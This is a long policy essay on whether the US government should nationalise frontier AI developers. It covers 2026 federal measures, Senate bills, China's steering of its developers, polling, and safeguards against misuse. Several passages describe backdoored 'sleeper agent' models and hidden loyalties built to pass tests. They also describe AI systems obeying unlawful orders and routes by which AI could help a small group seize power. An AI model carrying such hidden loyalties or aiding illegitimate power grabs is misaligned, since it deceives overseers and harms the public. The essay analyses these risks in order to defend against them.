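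On 4 October, Trump announced a new body to coordinate federal AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it alongside Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

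The task force's 120-day report is due around 1 February 2027. Part of the task force's job is to find ways for the government to respond better to incidents with the powers it already has. That could make future responses somewhat less improvised than the one to Fable 5, though the task force can't give itself new powers.

The force seems unlikely to recommend slowing down. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Anthropic could also doubt that it will get a fair hearing, since Michael, one of the force's leaders, will help recommend what role the government should play while his department is fighting the company in court.

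Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in statutes and older documents. The order also asked officials to draft a legal definition within 60 days. If the government uses one term for both a customer-service chatbot and a system far more capable than any human, it will be harder to write a law that applies only to the second.

### Nationalisation in two Senate bills

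Congress has done no more than ask officials to consider nationalisation. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, includes the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which the Cairo Review describes as an early sign of contingency planning.

The same words appear in an earlier bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI systems. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would also develop options for government oversight, including nationalisation, for "preventing or managing" artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

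The clause would require officials to prepare proposals, but it would not authorise anyone to take over a company. Congress would have to pass another law to carry the proposals out. With the word "preventing", the bill treats nationalisation as one possible way to stop anyone building superintelligence, whereas Aschenbrenner wants a government project to build it first.

The testing powers would have more immediate effect. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would also plan how to contain dangerous systems and help develop licensing procedures. Developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That is a thousand times the daily fine in Illinois for failing to file a disclosure statement. The bill went to a committee on the day it was introduced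 and seems to have made no progress since.

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire. They include the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and independent evaluation, much as the accord does. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Novak, in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*, counted at least 54 Democratic senators and 252 representatives within days of the election, with two Senate races and 25 House races undecided. He expects the Democrats to investigate the technology companies' dealings with Trump.

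Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's agreement, which might reveal why the government restricted Fable 5. Passing a law over his veto would be much harder, because even if Democrats won both undecided Senate races, they would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators.

### How China steers its developers

The Chinese government has more power over private companies than the American government does, which leads some people in Washington to assume that it could nationalise its AI developers overnight. The Cairo Review thinks this is partly true but misleading, because Beijing can already get most of what it wants by other means:

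- **Filing rules.** Officials can use registration and security assessments to delay or refuse a launch. Rules on data and cybersecurity reviews give them further opportunities to intervene.
- **Procurement.** State-owned companies and public bodies are large customers. A developer that fits the government's plans, such as the "AI Plus" campaign to spread AI through the economy, can expect more business.
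- **Computing power.** The government is pushing state-owned companies to invest in computing centres. Its latest five-year plan also covers the leasing of computing power and a national system for monitoring and directing its use. American export controls make advanced chips scarce, which probably makes this a stronger tool.
- **Party channels.** Officials can pass on instructions through the Communist Party and through informal "administrative guidance", which need not take the form of a published order.

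A Chinese company can probably refuse very little of this. It may be able to bargain over details, but it could hardly expect to win a lawsuit against China's defence ministry like the one Anthropic brought in San Francisco.

Beijing has good reason not to seize China's AI companies. The best of them depend on skilled young engineers, commercial customers, open research and intense competition. A nationalised laboratory might lose its best people and spend its time reporting to officials, and so fall behind even with privileged access to computers. Chinese policy documents emphasise pay, recruitment and support for private firms, which suggests that officials understand the problem. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy.

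The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing might change its mind if a developer became indispensable and then resisted guidance, if Chinese developers moved too much of their computing abroad, or if a model caused a serious security or political incident. A crisis over Taiwan could have the same effect, as could evidence that an American developer had crossed a dangerous threshold. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licences, compulsory access for officials and partnerships with state companies.

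Steering risks slowing companies down, because requirements that each seem reasonable add up. China also gains less from its system if foreigners misread it. American analysts often treat Chinese developers as effectively state bodies, while Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the state. Each side can then use the other's controls to justify tightening its own.

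### Whether the smaller tools are enough

The American record is easier to judge with the measures side by side.

| Measure | Who decided, and with what power | What a developer could refuse | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties, 2023 | The president, under the DPA | Particular tests, but not reporting | The next president ended them |
| Supply chain designations | The defense secretary, under two procurement laws | The Pentagon's terms, at the cost of defence business | Courts struck down one and upheld the other; a request for rehearing followed |
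| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Anthropic, with no government order | Everything | Anthropic later built a public version of a successor |
| 30-day review | The president, by executive order | Everything, at least formally | Still voluntary |
| Restriction of Fable 5 | Several agencies, probably using export controls | Apparently nothing | The government lifted it |
| White House accord | The president and six companies, by agreement | Everything | No law has followed |

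Cheng and Katzke correctly predicted the kind of tools the government would use and the security worries behind them. They were less accurate in expecting controls to build up, which have instead come and gone with presidents and news events. The absence of a takeover doesn't yet favour their prediction over Aschenbrenner's, because he did not expect a government project before late 2026 either.

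The record shows that a government can learn about models, test them and briefly hold one back without owning the developer. It is less clear that the government can make an unwilling developer comply. The Pentagon never got Anthropic to drop its two limits and had to look to other suppliers, which works while there are several good ones. If each of five suppliers independently had a 30% chance of refusing a demand, the chance of all five refusing would be about 0.2%. If one developer pulled far ahead, the government would face a 30% chance of refusal from the only supplier that mattered, and would have a much stronger motive to take that developer over. The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that this situation may not be far off.

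Supporters of nationalisation could fairly say that these tools have yet to face that test. But the failures so far came mostly from missing rules, and changing the owner would not supply them. If the government had owned Anthropic, someone would still have had to decide whether the jailbreak made Fable 5 too dangerous to release, what evidence to rely on, and who could overrule the decision. Public ownership might even have made a mistake harder to correct, because the company that publicly disputed the decision would have been part of the government.

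A statute could fill much of the gap if it had the safeguards that critics of emergency powers want, such as written reasons, court review and an expiry date. A judge could read the reasons in secret if necessary. Speed would matter as much as fairness, so a special court or panel would have to rule within days. The appeals court in Washington ruled 205 days after the Pentagon's notice, which is far too slow for a dispute over a model that will be obsolete within months.

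Even with such a law, the government would be doing something new if it tried to stop a model's training or internal use. The American measures covered information, military contracts and public release, and none compelled a developer to pause its research. For people who expect AI systems to automate that research soon, the power to stop training and internal use matters most, and nobody yet knows whether a government can use it effectively on a company it does not own.

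## Authoritarian misuse and democratic legitimacy

A government or company that could direct frontier AI could also turn it on its opponents. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize or abuse power needed many people to help, and sometimes those people refused. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. He gave up after four days because civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city.

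Soldiers can also refuse orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out of parliament, and the lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had been slow to act.

AI systems that replaced soldiers, officials and workers would remove this check if they obeyed whoever controlled them. Replacing only some of these people would still weaken it. Alan Rozenshtein says in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's video-analysis system, can now do work that once took 2,000. That means 1,980 fewer people who might object or talk to a journalist.

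AI also makes refusals less independent. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 army units, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. All 20 would obey only about 12% of the time. If copies of one AI model with the same 90% chance of obeying run all 20 units, they will usually make the same choice, so the order would succeed about 90% of the time. Human units influence one another, so the real difference would be smaller. This correlation would protect a democracy if the model reliably refused unlawful orders, because every copy would refuse.

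### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power.

One way a head of state could use AI to seize power is to replace people in the army and civil service with systems openly built to obey him alone. He could justify this by citing efficiency or competition with a rival country. He might not need many such systems, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside.

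A model could also be given a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but secretly serves a particular person or group. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Anthropic researchers, showed that a simple version is possible. The researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty that could guide a model through a coup would be much harder to instil. But once AI does most AI research, a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to its successors.

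The remaining route is exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. A few people with such systems could do the work of a large organisation without recruiting anyone who might expose them. Their advantage would be greatest during an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months could produce a very large gap in ability. Restrictions meant to prevent misuse can also create exclusive access, as happened on a small scale when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview.

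| Route | State project | One dominant company | Several regulated companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Very exposed, because the president commands the project and the armed forces | Less exposed, because the company has no army | Exposed if the government can find one compliant supplier |
| Hidden loyalty | Exposed, because secrecy limits outside testing | Very exposed, because one corrupted model could reach every customer | More places to insert a loyalty, but each model reaches fewer users |
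| Exclusive access | Very exposed, because no outsider has a comparable system | Very exposed, for the same reason | Fairly safe until one company pulls far ahead |

A state project protects least against AI systems that are openly loyal to particular leaders. It would also have exclusive access by design, because its supporters want it to have better systems than anyone else. This concentration of power was Forethought's main objection to merging the Western projects.

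An AI model with a hidden loyalty to one person would be more useful to the head of a dominant AI company than to a leader who already commands soldiers. The company may sell the same model to the army, the police and the companies that run the power grid.

Competition among several companies is the best protection against exclusive access, but it also makes it easier for a president to find a supplier willing to build obedient systems. Anthropic's limits on military use applied only to its own models. A government doesn't need a supplier's consent to use an open-weight model.

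### How AI could enlarge the presidency

A president could gain a great deal of power without a coup. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, describes five ways this could happen. He thinks all of them fit existing constitutional law and are achievable with today's AI or systems only a few years away, so none depends on AGI.

The emergencies that justified emergency powers in the past were rare and eventually ended, but AI could help foreign attackers keep up a constant threat. Rozenshtein imagines an attack on the power grid, after which the president orders AI systems to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. The president's own AI systems might also decide what counts as the next emergency.

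The second mechanism, perfect enforcement, concerns ordinary law. Officials have always had to choose which offences to pursue, and Congress set harsh penalties on that assumption. If a fine is $1,000 and the authorities catch one offender in a hundred, the average offence costs $10 in fines. With perfect detection it costs $1,000, even though the law hasn't changed. Rozenshtein's example is a system that finds every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each. He concedes that such a system might be more accurate and consistent than human officials.

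He calls the third "information dominance". The First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech, and AI makes it almost free to send each citizen a different message. A president facing a scandal could flood social media to bury news of a congressional investigation. This scenario is less convincing while opponents can reply with equally good AI, but a state project with exclusive access could take that ability away.

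The fourth is what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box", an AI system that nobody can fully explain inside a programme that few people are allowed to see. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a military AI detects an intrusion at 3.47 am and disables foreign air defences within three minutes. The president finds out at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later from CNN.

The fifth mechanism would tighten the president's control over the government. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the president should control everything the executive branch does, but no one person can supervise nearly 3 million employees. An AI trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against his likely wishes and supply an opinion on matters he had never considered. The government took a small step in this direction in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency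 used Meta's Llama 2 to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Meta could not refuse this use because the model's weights were open.

Rozenshtein probably overstates how readily courts defer to the executive. He mentions President Trump's tariffs as a use of emergency powers, but the Supreme Court struck them down four months after his lecture. Even so, the tariffs had been in force for about a year, and an AI system could do a lot of harm in that time.

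None of the five mechanisms requires the state to own a developer. A government can buy or download what it needs, so keeping the companies private would not block these mechanisms. Nationalisation would increase the risk mainly by removing suppliers that can refuse.

### An unfinished research agenda

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) set out what lawyers still need to work out. They do not object to AI in government as such, but they worry that AI officials would not refuse unlawful orders by default and would not leak evidence of abuses such as those at Abu Ghraib. AI could also act before a court had time to issue an injunction, or hack a politician without revealing that the government was responsible.

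O'Keefe and colleagues' agenda consists mostly of questions. They ask whether government AI could automatically obey court orders or report abuses to Congress, whether Congress should have to approve each system for each purpose, and whether citizens need a new right to sue for damages when government AI violates their rights. They also ask whether Congress and the courts need better AI of their own, since the executive has more uses for the technology and can act as one body. A government that took over AI development in the next few years would do so before anyone had settled these questions.

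### Sacks's warning about surveillance

In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made a related objection to Senator Sanders's plan for public shareholdings. He wrote that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government, and that America might beat China but "end up with a CCP-style social credit system", as Lichtenberg reported.

Sacks's comparison is missing a step, because owning shares in a company doesn't give officials access to its users' data. China's government has extensive surveillance without owning most of the country's leading AI developers. Its social credit system is also less unified than the name suggests, consisting largely of separate blacklists rather than a single score for every citizen.

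The warning applies better to full nationalisation. AI companies hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Investigators who want to read them normally have to use a legal process that the company can contest. The Fourth Amendment would still protect users of a state-owned service, but the agency holding the conversations would be part of the same government as the investigators. Nationalisation would therefore require legal limits on police access to the developer's records.

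### Who may take the risk

Both arrangements also face an objection about legitimacy, because even a developer that never misuses its AI needs some right to put other people's lives at risk. Customers accept a company's terms and investors accept that they might lose money, but neither can consent on behalf of everyone else. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* argued in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had decided for everybody that AGI should exist.

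In a free society, people may build what the law does not forbid. Companies can defend their AI development on this principle, and point out that nobody authorised the inventors of the car or the internet either. The principle works well when victims can sue and society can correct its mistakes, but it doesn't cover a risk of human extinction. The companies' claim to be acting within their rights is therefore weakest if their own warnings of extinction are true.

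Whether a state has a better claim depends on where its authority comes from:

- **Elections.** Voters can remove a president, but they cannot remove a chief executive. However, an election is a choice between candidates on many issues at once, and says little about a project that nobody mentioned in the campaign. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court has justified presidential control partly by the fact that the whole nation elects the president. He does not think this is a good argument.
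- **Statute.** When Congress passes a law, opponents can speak against it, the public can see what it permits, and judges can enforce its limits. A statute can authorise a private company as well as a state project, by defining which risks the company may take and on what conditions.
- **Consent beyond one country's borders.** Americans make up about 4% of the world's people, and the 77 million who voted for Trump in 2024 make up less than 1%. Neither an American election nor an American statute can give consent for the rest.

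A secret project that a president started by decree would get its democratic legitimacy only from his election, and that legitimacy would be weak because voters cannot punish a decision they don't know about. The project would be hardly more legitimate than a company's, and in one respect less so, since citizens know that the companies exist and can ask Congress to stop them. A public project that Congress had debated and could end would be much more legitimate than either. A classified programme with secret funding falls in between, because some elected members know about it but voters can't judge it.

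Consent from other countries is the hardest to get. If every affected person had to agree, no country could build a nuclear power station near a border. A more realistic standard would be to give other governments information about the risk and a serious chance to object. An allied project could meet that standard for its members, and a treaty could do so more widely, though some of the governments signing it would not represent their people.

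In early 2024, the Hyperdimensional newsletter's *AGI, Political Unrest, and How to Deal with It* argued that the US government already faced a legitimacy crisis, because many voters rejected presidents from the other party and officials were failing at basic tasks such as public safety. It argued that heavy regulation of AI could deepen the crisis. This argument is about whether people accept a government's authority, not whether the government has a right to it. Still, a state project that half the country saw as the other party's weapon would be dangerous even if Congress had lawfully approved it.

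### What Americans told pollsters

Polls can measure public acceptance, and several in 2026 included questions about control of AI. The most direct were in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* covers a poll of registered voters from the same month. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports opinions on regulation, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October AP-NORC survey.

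| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June | Who should "generally have the final say" in AI safety disputes | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight, June | Whether the federal government should have "authority to block the release" of an AI system found to pose a risk | Support 81%, oppose 19% |
| Verasight, June | Whether AI companies should have to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" | Support 69% when the question named no senator, 64% when it named Sanders |
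| Fox News, June | Whether Big Tech or big government is the greater threat to the country's future | Big Tech 52%, big government 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Whether the government has done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
| Los Angeles Times, October | How important it is for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 8 in 10 said "extremely" or "very" important |

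Most respondents want the government to be able to overrule AI companies, and the support crosses party lines. Verasight found that 48% of Republicans backed the stock transfer even with Sanders's name on it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

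The wording of the questions probably raised support. The question about blocking a release assumed that someone had already found a risk, without saying who. The stock question mentioned no costs and had no neutral answer option. Neither question was about whether officials should run an AI company, so the answers are not evidence of support for full nationalisation or a state project.

People also distinguish between a government that controls AI companies and one that uses AI itself. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection, But Remain Skeptical* found that more voters disapproved than approved of every government use of AI the poll tested, including in law enforcement and immigration. A state project would give the government the control over AI companies that people want, but also let it use AI itself, which they distrust. In the October poll, 67%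 disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Such doubts may depend on which party holds the White House.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted companies and government to share responsibility, and wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. These views are closer to support for regulation than to support for a government takeover.

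### Safeguards and who could remove them

An emergency is when a safeguard against misuse matters most, and also when officials have the best excuse to suspend it.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it in an emergency | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Authority spread over several officials and suppliers | The president, if it rests on an executive order | A statute without an emergency exception |
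| Access for Congress and the courts | The president, by classifying or withholding records | Funding that stops if officials withhold them |
| AI systems that refuse unlawful orders | Whoever can retrain or replace the model | Changes that need approval from outside the chain of command |
| Published rules for model behaviour | The developer, or officials who keep a military version secret | A duty to announce changes, and independent tests |
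| Whistleblower protection | The president, by dismissing watchdogs or revoking security clearances | A protected route straight to Congress |

Rozenshtein wants Congress to authorise the most capable government AI systems before officials use them, and wants emergency declarations to lapse after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed. He admits that a president could veto both measures. Congress would have more bargaining power if the president needed money for a state project, because it could write the limits into the funding law.

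Technical refusals are easy to remove. OpenAI had switched them off before the Hugging Face attack, and a government that held the weights could do the same without telling anyone. Officials could also keep a model's refusals to break the law but redefine what is lawful, because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that the executive branch treats as binding. A narrow rule, such as never helping to detain legislators or stop a vote count, would be harder to reinterpret. For military systems, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an enemy could exploit limits that commanders cannot override.

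OpenAI and Anthropic already publish rules for their public models, and Anthropic's rules require Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the published rules. But this comparison won't reveal a hidden loyalty designed to pass tests, and outsiders can't make it for a secret model.

Whistleblowers could expose both problems, if enough people still work on the systems to notice them. The official channels for reporting abuses have proved fragile. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, federal agencies' internal watchdogs, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Intimidation would be less effective against AI that automatically reported abuses to Congress,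 but the people it was meant to monitor might be able to retrain it.

Nearly all of these safeguards are stronger when a separate company holds the model. Officials who wanted to change the model would then need the company's help, and the company could go to court. That protection would disappear if the company wanted the same thing as the officials.

### The reply that private power is worse

Supporters of a takeover can answer that a company with superintelligence would be at least as dangerous as a president and much less accountable. A president faces elections, term limits, impeachment and the Bill of Rights. A founder who holds most of the votes in his company faces none of these, and the First Amendment does not stop him from silencing critics on his own platform. The public has moved towards this view. In a 2019 Fox poll, 58% of voters saw big government as the greater threat and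 35% saw tech companies as the greater threat. In 2026, Big Tech led by five points. That lead is small enough to be chance, but the margin has moved 28 points since 2019, which is too much to be explained by chance.

For now, the state can restrain a company more easily than the reverse. Police can arrest a chief executive, and a court can freeze his company's assets. A president who controlled the best AI would also command most of the people with the power to stop him. But the reply from supporters of nationalisation becomes stronger as AI improves, because a company with a large enough secret lead might be able to defeat the police and the army, and by then it would be too late for a regulator to act.

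This supports giving officials early access to what the companies are building, and the power to halt it. A president who halts a model can't use it to watch anyone or to replace a disobedient army. But he could still use the power to favour one developer, or threaten a halt to get a model with fewer limits. The law would therefore need to provide for court review and require the regulator to apply the same published test to every company.
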